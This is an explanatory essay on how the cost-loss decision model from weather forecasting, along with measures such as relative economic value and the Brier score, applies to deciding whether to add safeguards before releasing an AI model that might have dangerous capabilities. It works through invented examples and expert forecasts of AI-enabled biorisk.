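# How forecasts of AI capability turn into better release decisions when the forecasts keep changing

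## The decision that a capability forecast is meant to inform

A capability forecast is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do, made before anyone has built or tested it. Most interest in these forecasts concerns a few dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A developer that expects its next model to have one of these abilities can delay the release, restrict who gets access or build stronger safeguards. Each of these steps loses the developer time or money, and the loss is needless if the model turns out to lack the ability.

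Suppose a company plans to release a new model in the autumn. Its staff think the model might be able to coach someone with no training in biology through making a pathogen, but they aren't sure. Proper safeguards would mean software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy and run) and probably some months of delay. The company has to decide whether to add these safeguards before it knows whether the model has the ability. People may die if it skips them and the model does have the ability, while adding them to a model that lacks it would waste money and months of time.

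### Thresholds, frameworks and triggers

Developers have tried to settle part of this choice in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under the approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer may release a model that is below the threshold, or one above it once adequate safeguards are in place.

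A safety framework is a published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three companies had already released detailed frameworks: Anthropic (its Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (its Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (its Frontier Safety Framework). They covered threats including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves without human help, and the automation of AI research. A later edition lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

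A threshold has no effect until someone attaches it to evidence. That is the job of a trigger: a rule, written in advance, that specifies which evidence sets off which action. "The model gives a novice serious help with a bioweapon" would be a threshold. "If novices using the model complete twice as many laboratory steps as novices using a search engine, we postpone the release" would be a trigger. (Both are made up.)

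Writing the rule early helps because people reason badly once they know the result. Koessler and colleagues argue this about limits on estimated risk, where companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and the argument also applies to capability tests. But they also acknowledge that a company that knows which number will stop a release has a motive to produce a lower one.

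### Forecasts and measurements

A trigger can use two kinds of evidence, forecasts and measurements. A forecast is a prediction about a model that nobody has built or tested yet, such as "there is a 30% chance that the model we finish in September will pass the biology threshold." A measurement is the result of testing a model that exists, such as "the September model solved 64 of the 100 virology problems."

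Safety frameworks rely mostly on measurements. METR describes frameworks under which developers evaluate their models during training and before and after deployment. A test halfway through training is slightly harder to classify, because it measures the half-trained model and also gives a basis for forecasting the finished one.

Koessler and colleagues point out that early in development, a developer can forecast training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers take on extra duties. But compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and Koessler and colleagues want it used only as a first filter, with tests of the model's capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards.

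Measuring a model's capability often reduces the uncertainty about it without ending it. Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a determined user would find later, and a model's good score on virology questions doesn't establish that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. After the test, the developer still has only a probability, though hopefully a more accurate one.

The larger practical difference between a forecast and a test result is lead time, the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Some safeguards take months to build. A forecast in March leaves time to build them, but by the time a test result arrives in September, the model may be finished and the launch date public. The decision is calculated the same way in both cases, because the calculation requires only a probability.

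### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists worked out that arithmetic for a more ordinary problem. Richardson uses the example of icy roads in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article for users of the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A road authority can grit the roads tonight at a cost C, or leave them untreated and suffer a loss L in accidents and delays if ice forms.

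A developer deciding whether to add safeguards before releasing a model is like a road crew deciding whether to grit a road that may ice over. The developer can take protective action at cost C or release the model without it, and the model either has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold. Each of the four combinations of action and state has an expense.

| | Model has crossed the threshold | Model has not crossed it |
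|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | C | C |
| **Do not protect** | L | 0 |

The top row is the same in every column because the developer pays for safeguards whether or not they turn out to be needed. In the bottom row, the developer loses nothing if the model is harmless and bears the whole loss if it is harmful.

Now let p be the probability that the model has crossed. The expected expense of each action is the average of its row, weighted by how likely each column is:

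- Protect: p × C + (1 − p) × C = C
- Do not protect: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL. Divide both sides by L and the rule is to protect when

p > C/L

and to take the risk when p is lower. If the two are exactly equal, either choice will do. The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and in this simplest version it is also the action probability, p*, above which the developer should protect. The ratio only matters between 0 and 1: if safeguards cost more than the loss they prevent, nobody should buy them at any probability.

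The rule can call for protection even when a crossing is unlikely. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not is right only for someone whose C/L is 0.5, and people with a lot to lose relative to the cost of protection should act at much lower probabilities. In Richardson's example, which uses real forecasts of unusually warm air, a user with a C/L of 0.1 who acted whenever the forecast probability reached 10% got 40% of the saving that perfect knowledge would have brought. The same user got no benefit from the forecasts when acting only on probabilities above 50%.

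C and L must be in the same units, but the units needn't be money. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) includes human suffering in the loss from a hurricane or a drought, provided someone can put a number on it. Putting a number on such losses is harder for AI, and the algebra doesn't show how to do it.

In the AI case, L has to be an average, because a model that crosses a threshold has not yet hurt anyone, whereas ice on a road does its damage directly. Koessler and colleagues list other factors that affect the harm, including how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. They also observe that companies setting thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and had given much less attention to how likely that harm was. L is therefore the expected loss from releasing,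 without protection, a model that has crossed the threshold. If such a release has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000, and otherwise does no harm, L is 100.

The rule also minimises average expense, which suits a road authority that makes the same decision every winter night. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, notes that a business with so little capital that a run of bad luck could ruin it would generally take precautions more often than the rule prescribes. A society worried about an engineered pandemic is arguably in the same position.

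### Where it came from

The usual citation is to the American meteorologist J. C. Thompson in 1952 and to Allan Murphy, a founder of the study of forecast quality, in 1977, as in *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model. Thompson's *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (1972) calls C/L the "critical ratio" and refers readers to his 1955 paper with Glenn Brier for the formal derivation. Glahn (2004), whose office was down the hall from both men, counts the 1952 and 1955 papers as landmarks.

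The idea is older than that. *Anders Angstrom and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) describes two largely forgotten papers, from 1919 and 1922, in which Anders Ångström characterised the users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the "risked value". Forecasters still use the same four cells to score forecasts, as in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rainfall up to six hours ahead.

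Murphy also wrote the well-known line, quoted by Palmer and Richardson, that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain value by changing what somebody does.

### An invented example

The figures used throughout are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. In arbitrary units, protective action has a cost of C = 10, and releasing a model without protection causes a loss of L = 100 if the model has crossed the threshold. The base rate, s, is 0.2, meaning one in five models of this kind crosses the threshold.

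The action probability is 10/100 = 0.1. A ratio of that size is not unusual. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates from weather studies that run from 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft and reach 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

A developer with no forecast can follow one of two policies, and a developer with a perfect one can follow a third.

| Policy | Average expense per model |
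|---|---|
| Always protect | 10 |
| Never protect | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Perfect foresight: protect only the models that cross | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Without a forecast the developer should always protect, at an average of 10, because the base rate of 0.2 is already above the action probability of 0.1. Perfect foresight brings the expense down to 2. It can't go to zero, since the one model in five that really is dangerous still needs its safeguards. The most that any forecast can save is therefore 10 − 2 = 8 per model. (The share of that 8 which a real forecast delivers is its relative economic value.)

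The possible saving of 8 per model comes entirely from safeguards that the developer could safely have skipped. Out of 100 models, 20 cross and 80 don't. A developer that always protects spends 10 on each of the 80 for no benefit, which is 800 in all, or 8 per model.

Our developer was already going to use safeguards at p = 0.2, so a new forecast changes the decision only if it is reassuring enough to put p below 0.1. A forecast that raises p to 0.7 may be alarming, but it leaves the decision and the expense unchanged, as does one that lowers p to 0.15. At p = 0.04, releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of 4, against a certain cost of 10 with them, so the developer comes out 6 ahead on average. That gain depends on the 4% being right, and the developer loses 100 if the reassurance proves false.

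If the base rate were lower, and only one model in twenty crossed the threshold, the average loss would be 5 from never protecting and still 10 from always protecting, so the developer's default would instead be to release without extra safeguards. The useful forecasts would then be warnings that a model will cross the threshold, and they could reduce the average loss by at most 4.5.

Thompson's 1972 study estimated how large such savings are in practice. From a survey of American farms, firms and other weather-dependent activities, he put the annual weather losses that adequate warnings could prevent at about $5.3 billion. Going from the forecasts of the day to perfect ones would have saved $739 million, or some 14% of that. He attributed $322 million of the saving, over two-fifths, to better use of forecasts no more accurate than the existing ones, which meant telling users how uncertain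 each forecast was so that they could apply their own ratio. Many of the loss figures were respondents' guesses, so the totals are rough.

### What the cost-loss model assumes

The simple version rests on five assumptions, and AI releases strain all of them.

- The developer decides once, whereas real users of forecasts decide again and again and carry the results with them, which is why *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for losses that compound and for trust that declines after repeated false alarms.
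- There is one forecast, so waiting a month for a better one isn't among the options.
- Protection removes the whole loss; where it removes only a part, Richardson shows that C should be divided by that part alone, which raises the action probability.
- The party that pays C is also the party that suffers L, although a developer pays for its own safeguards and most of the victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack would be other people.
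- The forecast has no influence on the event, which is a safe assumption about rain and a doubtful one about a model whose developer can read the forecast and change the training.

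## How forecast quality turns into decision value

The fall in expected expense that a forecast brings is its decision value, which economists call the value of information. For the developer in the running example it can't exceed 8 per model, the gap between the 10 it pays by always protecting and the 2 it would pay with perfect foresight. Relative economic value, V, gives the same quantity as a share of that maximum:

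V = (baseline expense − forecast expense) / (baseline expense − perfect expense)

The baseline is whichever policy loses less, always protecting or never protecting. A V of 1 means the forecast is as good as perfect foresight, and a V of 0 means the developer could ignore it and lose nothing. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) notes that V has no lower limit, because someone who trusts a bad forecast can end up far worse off than someone who ignores it.

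### Two warning systems

Suppose two teams offer to forecast which of the developer's planned models will cross the capability threshold. For each model, a team answers either "warning" or "no warning". A team's hit rate, H, is the share of models crossing the threshold that it warned about, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other models that it warned about.

The first team's method, System A, has H = 0.8 and F = 0.1. The second team's, System B, has H = 0.55 and F = 0, so it misses nearly half of the dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, of which 20 cross the threshold, the two systems produce these counts:

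| | Models that cross | Models that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: warning** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **A: no warning** | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| **B: warning** | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| **B: no warning** | 9 | 80 | 89 |

A developer that protects whenever System A gives a warning pays 10 for each of the 24 models with a warning and loses 100 on each of the four that System A missed. The total is 240 + 400 = 640, or 6.4 per model across all 100 models. The value of information is 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, and V is 3.6/8 = 0.45.

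Comparing System A with the developer's old habit of protecting every model gives the same 0.45. With System A, the developer skips safeguards on 72 harmless models, which saves 720. It also skips them on four dangerous models, which then cost 100 each instead of 10, adding 360. The net saving is 360 out of a possible 800.

B is more accurate than A by most ordinary standards. It is wrong about nine models in a hundred, compared with twelve for A. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. To score the two systems, we first convert each message into a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event happens after that message. The probability of a crossing is 16/24 (0.667) after a warning from A and 4/76 (0.053) after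 no warning. For B, the probabilities are 1 and 9/89 (0.101). The resulting Brier scores are 0.091 for A and 0.081 for B.

A forecaster who always quoted the base rate of 0.2 would score 0.16. A's score is 43% lower than that, and B's is 49% lower. Meteorologists call this percentage reduction the Brier skill score, a common measure of forecast skill, or accuracy relative to a simple baseline.

But B has no value to this developer, which would protect every model anyway. Even when B gives no warning, the probability of a crossing is 0.101, which is above the action probability of 0.1, so the developer still protects and its expense stays at 10. If it skipped safeguards whenever B gave no warning, it would save 800 on the 80 harmless models and lose 810 on the nine dangerous ones, for a V of about −0.01.

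### Messages on both sides of the action probability

A forecast has value only if its possible messages fall on both sides of the action probability. System A passes this test, with messages at 0.053 and 0.667 around an action probability of 0.1. System B fails it, with messages at 0.101 and 1. (The rule is for a decision made once. A message that changes nothing today can still matter if another forecast is on its way.)

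A forecast's value is how often a message changes the decision, multiplied by how much the change reduces the expected loss. System A gives "no warning" 76% of the time. Each time, the developer accepts an expected loss of 5.26 instead of a certain loss of 10, a reduction of 4.74. Multiplying 4.74 by 0.76 gives the 3.6 found above.

Accuracy can therefore improve a great deal with no effect on the decision. Suppose B's team gradually raises its hit rate from zero without ever raising a false alarm. Until the hit rate reaches 0.556, the probability after "no warning" stays above 0.1 and V stays at zero, although by then the Brier score has halved from 0.16 to 0.08. Raising the hit rate further, to 0.65, cuts the Brier score by only another 0.016 but lifts V to 0.21. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, describe the relationship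 between quality and value as non-linear because a small gain in quality may add much more value than a large one.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) give a close parallel from medicine in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have a tumour that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while missing the spread means the cancer comes back. One test finds 95% of the cases but gives false positives for half the patients without spread. The other finds 50% of the cases and gives false positives for 5% of the patients without spread. When the results are expressed as calibrated probabilities, the second test has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139), mostly because patients without spread are the majority.

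Assel and colleagues compare the tests by net benefit, which is the share of patients rightly treated minus the share needlessly treated, with needless treatments weighted by how harmful they are relative to missed ones. For a doctor who would treat at a 5% risk, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098. Treating every patient without testing gives 0.158. So a doctor who follows the second test, which has the better Brier score, does worse than one who treats everyone.

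### How value varies between users

System B is worthless here by a very small margin. With a slightly more expensive safeguard, and a C/L of 0.15 instead of 0.1, V would be 0.36. The worth of a forecast depends so heavily on who is using it that Richardson plots V as a curve, with the cost-loss ratio along the bottom. He gave an early account of the method in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998). For the two systems, assuming that users ignore a forecast when it would cost them money, the curves pass through these points:

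| C/L | V of System A | V of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.385 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.55 |

The curves cross at a C/L of about 0.385. If L is 1, C equals the cost-loss ratio. A user of System A protects 24% of models and suffers the loss on 4%, for an average expense of 0.24C + 0.04. The average expense for a user of System B is 0.11C + 0.09. The two are equal when 0.13C = 0.05, or C ≈ 0.385. Above that ratio, protection is so expensive that B's lack of false alarms saves more than A's extra hits.

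The definition of V determines where a curve peaks. Richardson's expression for V in terms of H, F, the base rate s and C/L has two cases. Let k be the odds of the event, s/(1 − s), divided by the odds form of the cost-loss ratio, (C/L)/(1 − C/L).

- If C/L is below the base rate, the default is to protect, and V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × k.
- If C/L is above the base rate, the default is not to protect, and V = H − F/k.

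The first formula multiplies the miss rate, 1 − H, by k. In the running example, k is 0.25/0.111 = 2.25, so each miss weighs heavily. For System A, this gives V = 0.9 − 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45, as before. The second formula divides the false-alarm rate by k, so false alarms weigh more as C/L rises.

When C/L equals the base rate, k is 1 and both formulas give V = H − F. As C/L moves away from the base rate in either direction, the penalty on errors grows, so V can't rise above H − F. It can stay level, as B's does, if there are no false alarms to penalise. V peaks at the base rate because always protecting and never protecting have the same expected cost there, which leaves a forecast the most room to improve on either default.

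The first formula also gives the value of improvements. Removing all of System A's false alarms would raise its V for this developer from 0.45 to 0.55, while raising its hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise V to 0.675. A team with money for only one of these improvements would therefore gain more by reducing misses.

Real weather forecasts behave as the formulas predict. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, each event had a base rate of 0.1, and V peaked for users with a C/L of about 0.1. The study compared a set of 14 coarse forecasts, each started from slightly different conditions, with a single forecast at finer resolution. A day ahead, the single forecast did better only for users with a C/L between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. From about five days ahead, nearly all users gained more from the set of 14, because it provided many probabilities and each user could choose the one at which to act.

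However, the set of 14 did badly for users with very low ratios, who have the most to lose. For them, V fell slightly below zero. The lowest probability at which the set could prompt action was the one that applied when a single forecast showed the event. Users who should act at a lower probability had no better signal, so they were unprotected whenever all 14 forecasts missed the event. System B had the same weakness.

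A forecast with little overall skill can also be very useful. In Richardson's example, more than 20 mm of rain fell in a day on 2% of occasions. Five-day forecasts of such rain had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but users with suitably low ratios could get a V of around 0.6. A developer who judges forecasts only by their skill scores could therefore reject useful ones.

All these curves assume that H and F are known. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that users may get less value than calculated if conditions change over time or if the sample of past forecasts was small. Weather forecasters check their work against thousands of cases, but a developer that releases a few major models a year has far fewer, and its estimated hit rate of 0.8 could easily come from four hits in five cases.

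### Why accuracy and value are still linked

The Brier score measures decision value for many users rather than one. We again set L to 1 and imagine one user at every value of C between 0 and 1. They all see the same forecast probability, p, and each protects if their C is below p. We then compare their costs and losses with what they would have been under perfect foresight.

- If the event happens, everyone with C below p has protected, which was right. Everyone with C above p loses 1 when they could have paid C, an excess of 1 − C. Adding up this excess for all values of C from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2.
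- If the event does not happen, everyone with C above p has done the right thing. Everyone with C below p has wasted C, and adding up the waste from 0 to p gives p²/2.

In both cases the total is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Averaged over many forecasts, the crowd's expense above perfect foresight is therefore half the Brier score. That is 0.046 for System A and 0.040 for System B, so B is the better system for this crowd.

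The result goes back to two separate papers of 1966, one by Murphy and one by Shuford and colleagues. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate it for machine learning. (Their printed theorem leaves out the factor of one half that their own cost table implies, which makes no difference to which forecast comes first.)

The Brier skill score is therefore the crowd's total saving divided by its largest possible saving. Palmer and Richardson use this to estimate what skill is worth in money. They suppose that perfect weather forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, so a skill score of 0.2 (in a version that also averages over different amounts of rain) would be worth €20 billion. They describe the Brier skill score as the average of V over all users, which is only roughly right. System A's unweighted average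 V is 0.28, while its Brier skill score is 0.43, because its V is highest for the users with the most to save.

The weak point is the assumed mix of users. More than 60% of them have a cost/loss ratio (C/L) above 0.385 and so do better with B, but the real ratios that Richardson collected were all 0.125 or lower. *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts* (Wilks, 2001) examined whether a single number could summarize a value curve and found that the answer can depend very strongly on the assumed distribution of users' ratios.

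Plain accuracy, the percentage of correct calls, suits even fewer users. Flores and colleagues show that it ranks forecasts the way a user with a C/L of exactly 0.5 would, someone for whom a needless precaution is as bad as a missed event. The developer in the example has a C/L of 0.1. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score.

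Their remedy is to average only over a plausible range of cost-loss ratios. This also addresses Assel and colleagues' objection that the Brier score includes cost-loss ratios that no real user has. Over the range from 0.05 to 0.2, System A delivers 55% of the possible saving and System B 29%, so the ranking reverses. A developer can choose A without knowing its exact ratio, as long as it is confident that the ratio is well below 0.385.

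Changing the scoring rule without limiting the range of ratios doesn't reliably help. Log loss, the other standard score for probabilities, gives extra weight to users with very low and very high ratios. Because it weights both ends equally, B still scores better, at 0.29 against 0.31 (lower is better).

### When one forecast is better for everyone

Sometimes one forecast is at least as good as another for every user, whatever decision they face. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that this is true when someone who sees only the first forecast could imitate the second by adding noise. They would replace each message from the first with one of the second's messages, chosen by a random draw whose odds depend on the message they saw but not on the true state of the world. If this reproduces the second forecast's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the second contains no information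 that the first lacks, and statisticians call the first "sufficient" for the second. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if every user does at least as well with the first forecast, the second can be imitated in this way.

Neither system passes the test. A third of A's warnings are false and nothing in them shows which, so someone who sees only A's messages can't imitate B. B gives the same message for the nine crossings it misses as for the 80 harmless models, so someone who sees only B's messages can't imitate A. If B's team issued extra warnings at random until its false-alarm rate reached A's 0.1, its hit rate would rise only to about 0.6.

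A third system with A's hit rate of 0.8 and B's false-alarm rate of zero would be at least as good as either system for everyone. It would warn of 16 models, all of them dangerous, and keeping only 11 of those warnings, chosen at random, would reproduce System B.

With two messages, one system is better for every user only if its probability of the event is at least as low after "no warning" and at least as high after "warning" as the other's. A has the lower probability after "no warning" (0.053 against 0.101), but B has the higher probability after "warning" (1 against 0.667), so the choice between them depends on the user.

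In a 1988 paper, Ehrendorfer and Murphy found that an accuracy measure such as the mean squared error generally can't establish whether one forecasting system is sufficient for another, unless its accuracy is above some rather high level. They recommended comparing systems on their basic characteristics, such as hit and false-alarm rates, rather than on a single score.

Accuracy is an even less reliable guide to a forecast's decision value when there are more than two possible outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) gives the example of an orchard owner choosing among three actions when the weather has three possible states, including frost and a harder freeze. In such problems, the more accurate forecast is not always the more valuable one. The same applies to a safety framework with several capability levels, each calling for different safeguards.

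### Two weather models tested on decisions

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) looked for the same effect in real forecasts. It compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each produced sets of 50 alternative forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The two models had similar standard scores for temperature, especially at the longest range.

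Raeth and Ludwig then scored the forecasts by how well simulated users fared when acting on them. In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants from cold. The plants die below some temperature between −4 and 4°C, and the costs of a missed frost and of needless protection vary from grower to grower. The grower chooses the action with the lower expected cost according to the forecast, and the actual weather then determines what the grower pays. The heat task has the same form, but a public authority decides whether to protect people, with thresholds from 30 to 38°C. In the wind task, a power company promises how much electricity it will deliver and pays a penalty if it falls short.

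In the frost task, the best model depended on how hardy the plants were. At 15 days ahead, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy plants but raised them by up to 11% for growers of delicate plants. In the heat task, it cut costs by up to 9% at ten days ahead for high temperature thresholds. In the wind task, it cut costs only slightly. Raeth and Ludwig guess that the power company's decision depends on the whole range of possible winds and that errors cost about the same across that range, so the company's costs follow the overall score more closely.

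Raeth and Ludwig's main standard score, the continuous ranked probability score, in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold, so a model that predicts hard frosts better than another model but mild frosts worse can get the same score. They checked whether one model's forecasts were consistently too warm or too cold. They thought this an unlikely explanation because their tests found no such bias at the longest ranges and the differences remained when both kinds of error were penalized equally.

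The study shows that rankings can flip, but it is weaker evidence of how much money is at stake. Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost functions because they found no published ones for weather decisions. They suggest that real ones are often commercially or politically sensitive. The 15% and 11% are the largest differences across many combinations of threshold and cost, so a typical grower would see a smaller difference. The data cover one year in Europe. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each model against a different weather record, which is common practice but could account for part of the difference.

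### Decision calibration

Forecasters can be scored by the expense a user incurs when acting on their forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig point out that this is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. A developer could score its two teams this way, using its own C and L, and it would pick System A.

Such a score misses some forecast errors, though, because it depends only on which side of the action probability a forecast falls. Suppose A's team claims that "no warning" means a 2% chance of a crossing, when the true figure is 5.3%. The developer skips safeguards either way and still pays 6.4 per model. But it expects to pay only 3.9, so it may set aside too little for the losses or drop other defences.

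Raeth and Ludwig therefore also measure decision calibration, which is how closely the cost a user expects from a forecast matches the actual cost. The difference is the cost gap, which here is 2.5 per model. A forecast can have a small cost gap and still be useless (one that gives the base rate for every model has no gap), so they look at the gap and the actual cost together. In the frost task, the machine-learning model's gap ranged from 19% smaller than its rival's to 15% larger, in much the same pattern as the costs.

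They calculate the gap between expected and actual loss for each forecast and then average the gaps, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. But the resulting figures mix miscalibration with unpredictability, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast shows a gap. For example, a correct 5% chance of losing 100 gives an expected loss of 5, but the actual loss is always 0 or 100.

Forecast errors change decisions when they fall close to the action probability. If B's team said that "no warning" meant 8% when the true figure is 10.1%, the developer would start skipping safeguards on 89 of every 100 models. It would expect to pay 8.2 per model but would actually pay 10.1, slightly more than if it had never hired the team.

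## Choosing the probability at which to act

The action probability of 0.1 used so far comes from an invented cost of 10 and loss of 100. A real developer or regulator has to estimate what its safeguards cost and how much loss they prevent, and decide whose costs and losses to count.

### When safeguards stop only part of the loss

Real safeguards leak. Users find ways round the filters that screen their conversations, and a thief who steals a model's weights can strip the filters out. Suppose that a dangerous model released with safeguards still causes an expected loss of R. The two expected expenses are then:

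- Protect: C + pR
- Do not protect: pL

Protection is cheaper when

p > C/(L − R)

The denominator is the loss that the safeguards avert, as in Richardson's version for weather. If safeguards in the running example stop 80% of the loss, R is 20 and the action probability rises from 0.1 to 10/80, or 0.125. If they stop only half, the action probability rises to 0.2. This equals the base rate, so a developer with no forecast would do equally well by always protecting or never protecting.

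Even the small rise in the action probability to 0.125 changes which forecasts are useful. A "no warning" message from System B corresponds to a probability of 0.101, which is now below the action probability, so the developer can skip safeguards when it gets that message. B's relative economic value rises from 0 to 0.21, and System A's rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

Safeguards also come in different strengths, and each step up has its own action probability. Suppose a light safeguard costs 2 and stops half the loss, while the full set costs 10 and stops 80%. The light safeguard is worth using once p passes 2/50, or 0.04. Moving from the light safeguard to the full set costs another 8 and averts another 30, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 8/30, or about 0.27. At the base rate of 0.2, the developer should therefore choose the light safeguard. It would overspend if it compared the full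 set only with doing nothing.

### A worked example from biology

Experts have estimated the risk that somebody starts an epidemic with a model's help, both with and without safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked again on the assumption that AI models had gained various abilities.

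The median expert's first answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

For the influenza scenario, the experts also considered a set of safeguards. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Governments would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Assuming all these safeguards were in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

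The package therefore averts 0.85 percentage points of annual risk. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, that comes to 850 expected deaths a year, and at an illustrative $10 million per death it comes to $8.5 billion. Safeguards costing $1 billion a year would pay for themselves once the probability that AI has this ability passes 1/8.5, or about 12%. (Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% would give $11 billion and an action probability of 9%, but those two figures belong to different scenarios.)

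The answer moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Loss averted per year | Action probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 12% |
| Safeguards cost $200 million | $8.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Safeguards cost $5 billion | $8.5 billion | 59% |
| Safeguards avert half as much risk | $4.25 billion | 24% |
| Each death counts as $5 million | $4.25 billion | 24% |
| The average epidemic kills a million people | $85 billion | 1.2% |

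The number of deaths is especially hard to estimate because 100,000 is only the survey's minimum for an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that number for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his scenario, AI lets an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He thinks this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

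That is also a rise of 0.85 points, but Righetti puts the extra deaths at 12,000 a year because he thinks a single epidemic could kill millions. At $10 million per death, a $1 billion safeguard that prevented all of them would be worth buying at a probability of 0.8%. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave medians that imply about 6,000 extra deaths, which raises the action probability to 1.7%. All of them were very unsure, and Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

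The 12% also leaves out illness, economic damage and attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 people. Counting them would lower the action probability. C should also include the legitimate research that overcautious filters obstruct, which would raise it. Finally, the calculation uses the median expert's estimate, but an expected loss requires the average, and a few experts who think the risk is very high can pull the average far above the median.

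No AI company could put this package in place by itself, either, because it includes a law on DNA sales. That law would presumably prevent some attacks that don't involve AI, so governments might want it whatever the value of p. The experts were also estimating the effect of AI in general, but one developer's safeguards prevent much less harm if a rival offers an equally capable model without them.

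### Two errors in opposite directions

The developer still needs a value for p, and the forecasters were far off. Most didn't expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Anyone who took "after 2030" to mean "no need to prepare yet" would have been unprepared. A median date doesn't give the probability used in the cost-loss rule. Someone whose median is 2031 could, without contradiction, put a 15% chance on a crossing in the next year, which would justify safeguards at an action probability of 12%. A developer should therefore ask its forecasters how likely a crossing is to happen before the planned release, and treat their median date as background.

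Forecasters have also erred the other way, by expecting too much of the models. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict what share of each group would finish all three core tasks. The median predictions were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

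That is about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the forecasters had expected the language models to more than double the success rate. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

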